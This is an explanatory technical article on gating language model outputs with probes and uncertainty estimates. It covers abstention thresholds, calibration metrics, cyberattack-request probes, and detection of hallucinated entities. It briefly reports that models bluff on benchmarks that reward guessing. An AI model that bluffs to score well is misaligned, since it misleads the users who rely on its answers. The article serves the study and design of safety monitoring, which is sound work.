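# Using internal risk or uncertainty estimates to gate language model behaviour

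## What is an internal gate, and when should it stop an answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it usually produces an answer, piece by piece, even when it lacks the information to answer correctly. An internal gate is an addition to the model that controls whether the answer reaches the user. It uses some of the numbers the model computes while producing the answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong, or the exchange to be harmful. When that estimate crosses a chosen level, the gate stops or diverts the output. The gate is called internal because it uses these numbers, unlike filters that use only the input and output text.

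### From text to probabilities

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token (a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step updates every vector with information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. The token "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence, but after a few layers its hidden state differs between "river bank" and "savings bank" because attention has mixed in information from the preceding word.

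After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the most recent token by a large matrix, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities that add up to 1. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. This product is a rough guide to the model's confidence, because it is the probability of one particular wording. A model that has reliably learned a date may still split its probability between "12 May" and "May 12".

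A probe takes its evidence from the hidden states a model computes before its output. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant to get a sum z, and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), to convert z to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88 and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. To find the weights, researchers collect examples with known labels (right or wrong, harmful or harmless), record the model's hidden states for each one, and adjust the probe's weights, leaving the language model unchanged, until the probe's output fits the labels as well as it can.

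In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes of this kind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took one hidden state per token from a layer in the middle of the model. Their simplest probe computes the weighted sum at every token, averages the sums over the prompt, and then applies the sigmoid. Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The model has to compute its hidden states anyway, so the only addition is the probe's own arithmetic, whereas having a second language model read every exchange could double the computation.

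### Estimate, threshold and action

A probe produces an estimate, which becomes a gate when someone adds a threshold (the level at which the system reacts) and an action (what the system then does). Discussions of "uncertainty" in language models often conflate these three parts, although each can fail separately and they need different fixes. If a system declines too many questions it could easily have answered, its estimate may be poor, or the estimate may be good and the threshold too strict. Changing the threshold requires no retraining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish forming a confidence signal from comparing it with a threshold to choose what to do, a distinction they take from research on decisions in humans and animals.

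When an answer is doubtful, a system can hedge it, abstain, look up a source and try again, or escalate the question to a stronger model or a person. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds asking the user a question and leaving out the doubtful details. For example, "sometime in autumn" may be a useful reply when "30 September" would be a guess.

Whether a gate should stop an answer also depends on what its estimate measures. An uncertainty estimate scores how likely the answer is to be wrong, while a risk estimate scores how likely the exchange is to do harm, even if its content is accurate. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Its uncertainty was very high, but the potential for harm was close to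 zero. One example of an attack prompt from Kramár and colleagues asks how to execute an SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input fields). Security textbooks cover the technique, so a capable model will probably describe it correctly, which would help an attacker. A gate on uncertainty would therefore let the answer through. Declining this request is called refusal, whereas declining the birthday question is called abstention.

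Risk and uncertainty overlap when a wrong answer is itself dangerous, as with a drug dose. But the uncertainty estimate need not include that danger. The danger can instead be used to set the threshold, so that the gate stops an answer at a lower level of uncertainty when an error would do more harm.

### When to abstain

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, then giving it earns on average

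p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This is at least zero, and so at least as good as abstaining, when p(1 + L) ≥ L, that is, when

p ≥ L/(1 + L).

The threshold is 0.75 when an error loses three times what a correct answer earns (L = 3), 0.5 when L = 1, and 0.9 when L = 9. If errors carry no penalty (L = 0), the threshold is zero and the best policy is always to guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this rule to explain why models bluff: most popular benchmarks grade with L = 0. They also note that no single L suits every question, since inventing an acronym's expansion does less damage than inventing an elevator's capacity limit.

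Telling a model the penalty for an error does not make it follow the rule. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating in each prompt how much credit abstaining would earn. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but at the settings equivalent to L = 3 and L = 9 all four scored below zero, so a program that never answered would have scored higher. Newer models have since replaced these four, but the result still illustrates the problem an added gate is meant to solve.

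If abstaining also carries a penalty of k points, because a human then has to look at the question, the threshold becomes (L − k)/(1 + L). With L = 3, a penalty of k = 1 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5, so the system should answer a good deal more often.

The rule predates language models. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out the optimal "reject option" for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Chow assigned a loss to each combination of true character and decision, including rejection, and had the machine choose the decision with the smallest expected loss. Chow's follow-up paper in 1970 gave the form people still use, in which the machine accepts the most probable reading if its probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise sends the document for a rescan or inspection by hand. With the point values above, t equals 1/(1 + L), which makes Chow's rule the same as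 the one described earlier.

Chow also showed that t determines the tradeoff between errors and rejections. At a threshold of 0.75, one in four borderline answers is wrong, so raising the threshold slightly withholds three correct answers for each error it removes. When L = 3, the benefit lost equals the harm avoided. Raising the threshold further withholds more than three correct answers per error, and Chow remarked that removing the last errors generally takes excessive rejection.

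### Ten answers, four thresholds

Here are ten invented answers, in order of the probability of being correct that an estimator gave them.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Outcome | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

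Coverage is the share of questions that the gated system still answers. With the threshold at 0.75 it answers six of the ten, so coverage is 60%. Five of those six are right, so accuracy on answered questions is 83%, compared with 70% with no gate. The false positive rate is the share of right answers that the gate stops, which here is two of seven, or 29%.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy on answered | False positive rate | Errors stopped | Points, L = 1 | Points, L = 3 | Points, L = 9 |
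|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0 of 3 | 4 | −2 | −20 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 78% | 0% | 1 of 3 | 5 | 1 | −11 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 83% | 29% | 2 of 3 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 100% | 86% | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the threshold makes the answers that get through more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. Answer 3 is the hardest error to stop because it has a high confidence score, and any threshold strict enough to block it also blocks five correct answers. Each threshold in the table scores the most points under the error penalty for which the formula recommends it, but with only ten answers, a different threshold could easily have scored best by chance.

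All these figures depend on the threshold, so researchers like to compare estimators by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 such pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect estimator would give 1.

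But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Kumaran and colleagues note that the rescaling they use to correct a model's confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. A distortion can also make the scores useless as probabilities without changing the AUROC. Squaring every score in the table preserves the order and the AUROC of 0.71, but then only answers 1 to 3 clear the 0.75 threshold. At L = 3, the system now loses one point instead of gaining two.

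How much harm this does depends on how one sets the threshold. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways of posing the problem: set a penalty for abstaining, maximise coverage under a maximum error rate on answered cases, or minimise the error rate under a minimum coverage. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to reject cases whose expected loss is above a threshold and choose randomly for cases exactly at it. Any score that puts the cases in the same order works too, provided one can find the right threshold, for instance from labelled examples. The squared scores are therefore good enough for someone who wants to answer the safest 60% of questions, but not for someone who plugs L = 3 into the formula. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows formally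 that once the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. This is why calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is important.

### When to block

The rule for harmful exchanges has the same shape. Let q be the probability that an exchange is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful one through and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Letting the exchange pass costs qH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)C. Blocking is cheaper when

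q > C/(C + H).

If missing a harmful exchange is 100 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the system should block any exchange with an estimated probability of harm above about 1%. How drastic this is depends on how rare harmful exchanges are.

Suppose one exchange in a thousand is an attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments had a false positive rate of 0.7% on short, ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. Out of 100,000 such exchanges, it would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 700 harmless requests, so nearly nine flags in ten would be false. Even a gate with a low false positive rate can therefore stop mostly harmless requests. Because attacks are rare in real traffic, a probe trained on a dataset rich in attacks will also give scores far too high to use as q there.

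Kramár and colleagues therefore choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates on a separate set of examples, instead of putting the harm of each kind of error into a formula. The weights are 50 for false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security, which resemble attacks. These weights apply to rates, not single cases. If one exchange in a thousand is an attack, harmless requests outnumber attacks 999 to 1, and a single missed attack counts about 100 times as much as a single false alarm in ordinary traffic, even though the weight on the false alarm rate is ten times larger.

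A gate can also escalate an answer to a more careful check. Suppose the check adds a loss of k and, for simplicity, always gets the answer right. Escalating then beats passing when q is above k/H, and beats blocking when q is below 1 − k/C. With C = 1, H = 9 and k = 0.2, two thresholds replace the single cut at 10%, and the gate passes answers when q is below about 2%, blocks them when it is above 80%, and checks everything in between. Real checkers make mistakes, which narrows the range worth checking, and a check with a loss above CH/(C + H), here 0.9, is never worth running. Kramár and colleagues build their cascade this way, with two thresholds on the probe's score and a prompted language model to judge the cases between them.

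## What does the estimator read inside the model?

A gate can only be as good as its score, and the score depends on which of the model's numbers the estimator reads. In every layer, the attention step and the small network each add a vector to a token's hidden state. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that each step from these vectors to the finished text discards information. A hidden state is a sum, so it does not record what each part of the model contributed. The output probabilities lose the length of the final hidden state, and comparing answers only by meaning ignores their wording.

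An estimator can benefit from discarding some information, such as differences in wording. When Liang and colleagues gave a small model an opinion question, it spread its probability over many phrasings of the same stance, so the probabilities suggested far more doubt than the meanings did. On a maths question, however, the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, and only the hidden state showed signs of uncertainty.

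### Next-token probabilities

The input that needs the least extra computation is the probability distribution over the next token, which the model already produces. An estimator can use the maximum probability, which is that of the most likely token, or the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how widely the distribution spreads. If a model gives option A of a four-option question 70% and splits the rest evenly, the maximum is 0.7 and the entropy is 1.36 bits. If option B gets the whole remaining 30%, the maximum stays at 0.7 but the entropy falls to 0.88 bits, because only two options have nonzero probability. For longer answers, a common score is the average log-probability of the tokens.

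These scores mix doubt about wording with doubt about facts, and they also miss confident errors. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) used a language model to rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions into plausible but false versions. They then sampled 15 answers per question from three models with no passage, with the true passage and with the false one. On questions where the false passage changed the answers from mostly right to mostly wrong, the models' uncertainty stayed low or fell.

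Their uncertainty measure uses the K largest logits (the scores before softmax), a₁ to a_K:

u = K / Σ(a_k + 1).

Large logits count as strong evidence and make the uncertainty u small. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who the president of the United States was. Applying the formula to the five logits printed for each case gives u = 0.051 with an uninformative passage and 0.045 with no passage. When the passage named a fictitious "Oliver Trump", the model repeated the wrong name and u was lowest, at 0.033.

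Adding a constant to every logit changes u but not the probabilities, so u depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. It is unclear how meaningful that level is, since the standard training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not fix it.

### One hidden state, before the answer

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so it can carry patterns that a single probability does not show. The earliest useful place to read one is the end of the question, after attention has been able to combine everything the user wrote and before the model has produced any text.

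Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tested almost the same point, the first output token. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict from one layer's hidden state whether six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters would answer trivia questions correctly. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 79%, which overstates how well the classifiers told right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma 2 9B, always predicting "right" would have scored 73.5%, while the classifier scored 78.5%, with an AUROC of only 0.62. The best AUROC on these questions was 0.77, for Qwen 2.5 7B. A linear probe might have done better, because each split in a decision tree uses a single coordinate and the relevant information may lie along a direction that combines many coordinates.

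An estimate made before the model starts its answer saves the most computation. If the score is poor, the system can go straight to a search or a stronger model, without first running the hundreds or thousands of forward passes that a long answer takes.

An estimator that reads the hidden state at the end of the question can't take the answer into account, because the model hasn't generated it yet. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 8 of 15 samples. The hidden state at the end of the question is identical in all 15, so the best this estimator can do is output 8/15 every time. An estimator that runs after the answer can give the eight right answers higher scores than the seven wrong ones.

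### The hidden states of the answer

A complete answer has a hidden state for every token, and the designer has to select or combine them. The last token's state is a simple choice because attention lets it draw on the whole answer. The designer can instead use the token that carries the content, such as the year in a sentence about a date, but finding it takes an extra step. Averaging all the states avoids that step but gives "the" as much weight as the year.

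Zhou and colleagues try to find the informative tokens automatically. They rank the tokens by uncertainty, average the hidden states of a selected few, and train a classifier on that average. They compare this with simpler choices on three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and three datasets. The table gives each method's mean AUROC over the nine model-dataset pairs.

| Estimator | Mean AUROC |
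|---|---|
| Token uncertainty from logits | 0.674 |
| Average log-probability | 0.685 |
| Probe on one token picked by its uncertainty | 0.724 |
| Probe on the exact answer tokens | 0.754 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.768 |
| Probe on several pooled tokens | 0.768 |

Hidden states work clearly better than output probabilities, and pooling works better than using one token picked by uncertainty. But the pooled probe is no better on average than a probe on the last token. It does better in five of the nine cases and worse on all three datasets with Qwen2.5-7B.

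It is also doubtful that the uncertain tokens are the ones that matter. Zhou and colleagues credit them in their conclusion, but according to the labels in their figure, one of the best pools on trivia questions combined the five least uncertain tokens with the end-of-text token.

The choice of layer is just as unsettled. Zhou and colleagues usually got the best results from middle layers, but say they have no principled way to choose one. Liu and colleagues found that their hidden-state classifiers improved towards the later layers. In practice, developers test several layers on held-out examples.

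When a model writes out a long chain of reasoning, an estimator can use the way uncertainty changes along the text. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) summarise the uncertainty over each chain by features such as its slope and how close it is to a straight line. On maths and logic problems, these features predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

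### Attention patterns

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, each head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token. Estimators use summaries of these weights, such as the share that falls on the user's prompt rather than on text the model has already generated. A low share can be a warning sign when the answer should come from a supplied document.

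The obstacle is memory, because a full attention map has an entry for every pair of tokens. One layer with 32 heads takes about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000. FlashAttention, a widely used way to compute attention, works through the map in small tiles and never stores the whole. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) compute the summaries during or just after that pass. FlashAttention already keeps a running sum of exponentiated scores for each token, which it needs for the softmax. Volodichev and colleagues add a second running sum that covers only the prompt, and divide it by the first at the end. Computing the statistics behind five published detectors this way added 16% to the time an 8-billion-parameter model took to process 2,000 tokens, and 1.4% at 35,000.

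These detectors judge whether a supplied text supports an answer, and they can read a different model from the one that wrote the answer. A small model processes the text and the finished answer, and a probe uses the small model's internal numbers. The approach can therefore be used with commercial models whose internals are closed. Across 12 pairings of benchmark and small model, adding attention features significantly improved F1 in six and significantly reduced it in none. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags.

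Attention weights show where information came from, but that source may be wrong, so an answer copied from a false document can look well supported.

### Changes from layer to layer

Most of the inputs described so far come from a single layer. Three recent designs instead track how the computation develops across layers, on the theory that an answer that forms gradually is more trustworthy than one that changes in the final layers.

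**MICE.** *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether a model's tool calls are correct. A tool call is a command that the model writes for another program to execute. The method uses the "logit lens", which multiplies an intermediate layer's hidden states by the model's output matrix as if that layer were the last, to get a draft of the command from each layer. In Llama 3 8B, drafts from roughly the first two-thirds of the layers look random, and later ones get closer to the final command. A separate language model measures how similar each draft is to the final command. A logistic regression or a random forest then takes the 31 similarities and the command's own probability as inputs.

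The test covered 50 tools, with 1,500 examples for training and 750 for the final evaluation. Subramani and colleagues scored the gate by expected utility, using the same points as the abstention rule in the previous section but replacing answering with executing a call. They set L to 1/9, 1 and 9, which gives thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

At L = 1/9, all the estimators did about equally well, because executing nearly every call is close to optimal. At L = 1, the random forest scored 0.07 to 0.10 points per call on three Llama models, while the model's own probability, recalibrated on the same training data, never scored more than 0.033. At L = 9, the forest scored 0.013 to 0.024 and the recalibrated probability scored zero. The raw probability lost between 0.3 and 1.5 points per call.

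MICE and the recalibrated scores were about equally well calibrated, so MICE's advantage is that it better separates right calls from wrong ones. Judging from the scores at L = 1/9, Llama 3 8B got about four calls in ten right. An estimator that always outputs 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated, but a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would never execute a call based on it. MICE scored 0.10 points per call, about a quarter of the roughly 0.4 that a perfect gate would score.

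The intermediate layers only partly explain MICE's performance. The command's probability was the most important feature in both classifiers, and logistic regression did about as well with that feature alone. When Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on tools missing from its training data, it no longer outperformed the recalibrated scores. MICE also takes more compute than an ordinary probe, because the second language model has to process a draft from every layer.

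**The path through the layers.** *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) uses the vectors that the small network in each layer adds at the last token of a multiple-choice question. The vector from layer ℓ is m_ℓ, and s_ℓ is the sum of these vectors up to that layer. The sums trace a path that ends at s_L, where L is the last layer. Eleven features describe the path's shape at every layer.

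| What the features measure | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Where the large steps occur | length of m_ℓ relative to the average; share of the total path length covered so far |
| Whether the path turns | cos(m_ℓ₋₁, m_ℓ); 1 − cos(m_ℓ₋₁, m_ℓ); cos(m_ℓ, s_ℓ₋₁) |
| Whether it heads for its endpoint | cos(s_ℓ, s_L); cos(m_ℓ, s_L), listed under two names; max(0, −cos(m_ℓ, s_L)); √(1 − cos²(m_ℓ, s_L)) |
| How direct it is | length of s_ℓ divided by the path length so far |

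The term cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A step of length 3 followed by a perpendicular step of length 4 covers a path of length 7 but ends 5 from the start, so the path's directness is 5/7, or about 0.71. Several of the eleven features can be computed from others, so fewer than eleven are independent. A linear probe receives each distinct feature at each layer, both alone and multiplied by the maximum probability, which makes 640 inputs for a 32-layer model.

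Eusebi and colleagues evaluate the probe by the area under the risk–coverage curve. They rank the answers from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the top one, top two, top three and so on, and average these rates. A lower score is better. The ten invented answers in the previous section score 18.7 out of 100, and moving their three errors to the end of the list would reduce that to 6.5.

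The test covered nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five tasks of 10,000 questions each. The probe beat maximum probability in 41 of the 45 model-task pairs. The largest improvement was 21.8 points, for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, where the score fell from 50.5 to 28.7 (lower is better). The median improvement was 3.3 points, and the large ones came mostly where maximum probability did badly. The probe also used about 8,000 labelled answers from the same task, while maximum probability needs none.

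Each feature has a geometric meaning, so one can see which parts of the path the probe associates with errors. For Qwen2.5 14B, these were mainly in the last quarter of the layers on a summarisation task, but spread across the layers on a reading task. Eusebi and colleagues fit a separate probe for every model and task. They tested only multiple-choice questions, so how the method would work on free text is unknown.

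**Disagreement between layers.** *Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) applies softmax to each layer's hidden state and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), for every ordered pair of layers. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Its value depends on the order of the pair. With natural logarithms, it is 0.51 when p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), and 0.37 when p and q are swapped. The softmax values only compare the relative sizes of the hidden state's coordinates and are not probabilities of tokens or any other outcomes.

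A model with 32 layers yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 divergences, while a single hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers. Boosted decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it, convert the divergences into a probability that the answer is correct.

On three models, the new method ranked answers slightly worse than a linear probe when training and test questions came from the same dataset, scoring 1.4 to 1.8 points lower on AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve, a ranking measure suited to unbalanced data). When the questions came from different datasets, the new method scored 1.0 to 2.9 points higher than the probe.

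Badash and colleagues also trained both estimators on a full-precision Qwen3 14B and tested them on a version with weights compressed to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. The new method again ranked answers better on average, with an AUPRC of 0.82 against 0.80 for the linear probe. But both estimators' probabilities were less accurate than always predicting 50%, which would score 0.75 on the paper's measure, one minus the mean squared error. The new method averaged 0.37 and the linear probe 0.32. A gate that sets its threshold by rank could still use either estimator, but putting their probabilities into the abstention formula would be a mistake.

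### How much do richer inputs add?

Papers that introduce a new input often also change the questions, labels and classifier, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, kept these fixed while comparing 19 inputs on five models and seven datasets. When a linear probe was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, simple inputs were hard to beat: the last or the average hidden state, and two summaries of attention. Adding the output probabilities to the hidden states reliably helped, while stacking the hidden states of all layers did not always help. Replacing the linear probe with a larger network helped little when the input was already strong.

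Combining different kinds of input also improved results in *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of error detection across languages and subjects. Hidden states, attention and probabilities together beat hidden states alone by 3.2 to 5.9 AUROC points on average, and probabilities alone by 7.7 to 9.5. Combining just two of the three gave most of that gain.

There is less evidence that the layer-to-layer designs improve on hidden states. Subramani and colleagues did not compare MICE with a hidden-state probe. Eusebi and colleagues compared their geometric features with a network trained on the raw hidden states of every layer, which is a stronger baseline than a linear probe. The features equalled or beat this network in 10 of the 45 combinations and came within one point in another 14. On summarisation, where the gains over maximum probability were largest overall, the network was better for all nine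 models, by 2.8 to 14.5 points.

For questions like those in the training data, a linear probe on one hidden state plus the output probabilities is a sensible default, and attention is worth adding when the answer has to follow a document. The stronger reason to use compact features is that they tend to lose less accuracy when the questions differ from the training data.

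## How is an error detector trained, and what does gating on it gain?

A probe needs labelled examples, and long answers are hard to label because, unlike trivia answers, they can be partly right. A page about a scientist's life can name the right university and an invented prize. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for such text. It scores every token as the model writes, and the score should be high on invented names, dates and citations. The paper covers every step from collecting data to testing the detector as a gate that stops answers.

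### Labels from a model with web search

Earlier fact-checking systems split an answer into claims, reword each one and search for evidence. A token-level probe needs labels on tokens, but rewording breaks the link between a claim and the tokens that expressed it. Obeso and colleagues therefore label entities, such as people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has a definite start and end, and a detector can score it as soon as the model has written it.

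Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts, and added LongFact++, which is about ten times as large and covers specialist topics, biographies, research citations and landmark court cases. Each prompt asks for as many specific details as possible, which gives the model many chances to invent something. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels count as hallucinated, the field's word for false content that a model presents as fact. Claude occasionally labelled text that the answer did not contain, so they discarded every entity they could not match to the original. They trained the detectors for their two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on about 25,000 answers from five models, including some short trivia answers.

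A person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. For a larger test, Obeso and colleagues had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. The labelling process found 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up, so the labels on ordinary answers may be less accurate.

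These error rates matter because most entities are true. If 25 of 100 entities were false, the process would flag about 20 of them and 12 of the 75 true ones, so more than a third of the "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. The detector is both trained and tested on such labels, so even a perfect detector would appear to make mistakes.

### A score for every token

The detector is the linear probe described earlier, applied to each token. For token i with hidden state hᵢ, the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity is

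pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The hidden state comes from a layer 95% of the way through the model. Training minimises

(1 − ω) Σ cᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ).

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over the labelled entities, with the maximum taken over the tokens of entity s. CE is the cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the label y is 1 (hallucinated) and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled entity and 1 for the rest. Without this weighting, the far more numerous background tokens would dominate the loss. The weighting also reduces the effect of errors that Claude missed, because their tokens count as background and the penalty for scoring them high is small.

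The loss includes a term for the maximum score because a labelled entity is often longer than the mistake in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Suppose the probe gives the four tokens scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. Before weighting, the token-by-token loss is 3.0 + 3.0 + 2.3 + 0.1 = 8.4, nearly all of it from low scores on tokens that contain no error. The loss on the maximum is 0.1, since one high score is enough. For a true entity, this term is small only if every token scores low.

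Obeso and colleagues raise ω gradually from 0 to 1, so training begins with a signal from every token and ends with the focus on the highest-scoring token in each entity. Using the maximum from the start would give the probe little to learn from, because only that token would affect the weights.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) explains mathematically why averaging does worse than taking the maximum when evidence is sparse. If a feature is active on one token in a hundred, averaging divides both its value and its training signal by a hundred, while the maximum preserves them. The paper's detector computes many learned features per token and takes the maximum of each separately, so it can combine evidence from a name in one sentence and a date in another. On long answers to LongFact++ prompts, it did at least as well as averaging and beat probes that read one fixed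 position.

### Adapters and the penalty for changing the model

A linear probe can use only information that is already linearly encoded in the hidden states, so Obeso and colleagues also train low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapters. An adapter freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million parameters in W. With adapters in all the layers before the probe, training can change the hidden states so that true and false entities are easier to separate.

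The model also uses those hidden states to choose its next token, so the adapters change what it writes. Obeso and colleagues limit this with a second loss:

(1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty.

The penalty is either the ordinary next-token training loss or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the adapted and original models' next-token probabilities. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, so 50% means no difference in quality.

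| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

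Without a penalty, the adapters improve detection by 0.04 but lower the model's MMLU score by 7.5 points and make its answers noticeably worse. The KL penalty at λ = 0.5 keeps about nine-tenths of the improvement and leaves the answers about as good as before. It penalises the change in outputs directly, whereas a stronger next-token penalty sometimes increased the divergence because the model overfitted to the training text.

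Most of Obeso and colleagues' detection results for adapters come from the next-token penalty at λ = 0.01, a setting that clearly damaged the 8B model's answers. Using that exact detector would require running the adapted model separately, on finished text. Judging by the table, switching to the stronger KL penalty would lower AUROC by only about 0.004.

### How well it detects errors

The next table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy, the baseline that needs the most compute, samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. The last column gives recall, the share of hallucinated entities caught, at a 10% false positive rate on long factual answers.

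| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Maths | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 72% |

Training included no medical prompts from this benchmark and no maths problems, so those columns test the detectors on unfamiliar material. The maths result is more surprising, because a wrong derivation need not contain any invented entity. The trivia scores overstate how well the detectors work, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five samples or wrong in all five. This removed the borderline cases, where a detector would struggle most.

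The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the entropy scores involved no training. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first trained a detector on all the output-side information together. Adding hidden states then raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) even found that the length-adjusted probability of the answer beat a linear probe by 0.02 to 0.10 AUROC on all five of their models with at least 410 million parameters. Each probe was trained on only about 400 trivia questions, a serious disadvantage against a baseline that needs no training. Still, some of the 0.15 lead that Obeso and colleagues report probably comes from the labelled data, and a trained combination of output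 signals would be a fairer baseline.

A detector's accuracy also depends on the kind of text it is trained on. On Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes when tested on trivia. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than long-answer probes when tested on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. Trivia is easier to label than long text because each question has a known answer, but trivia labels are a poor substitute for labels on long text.

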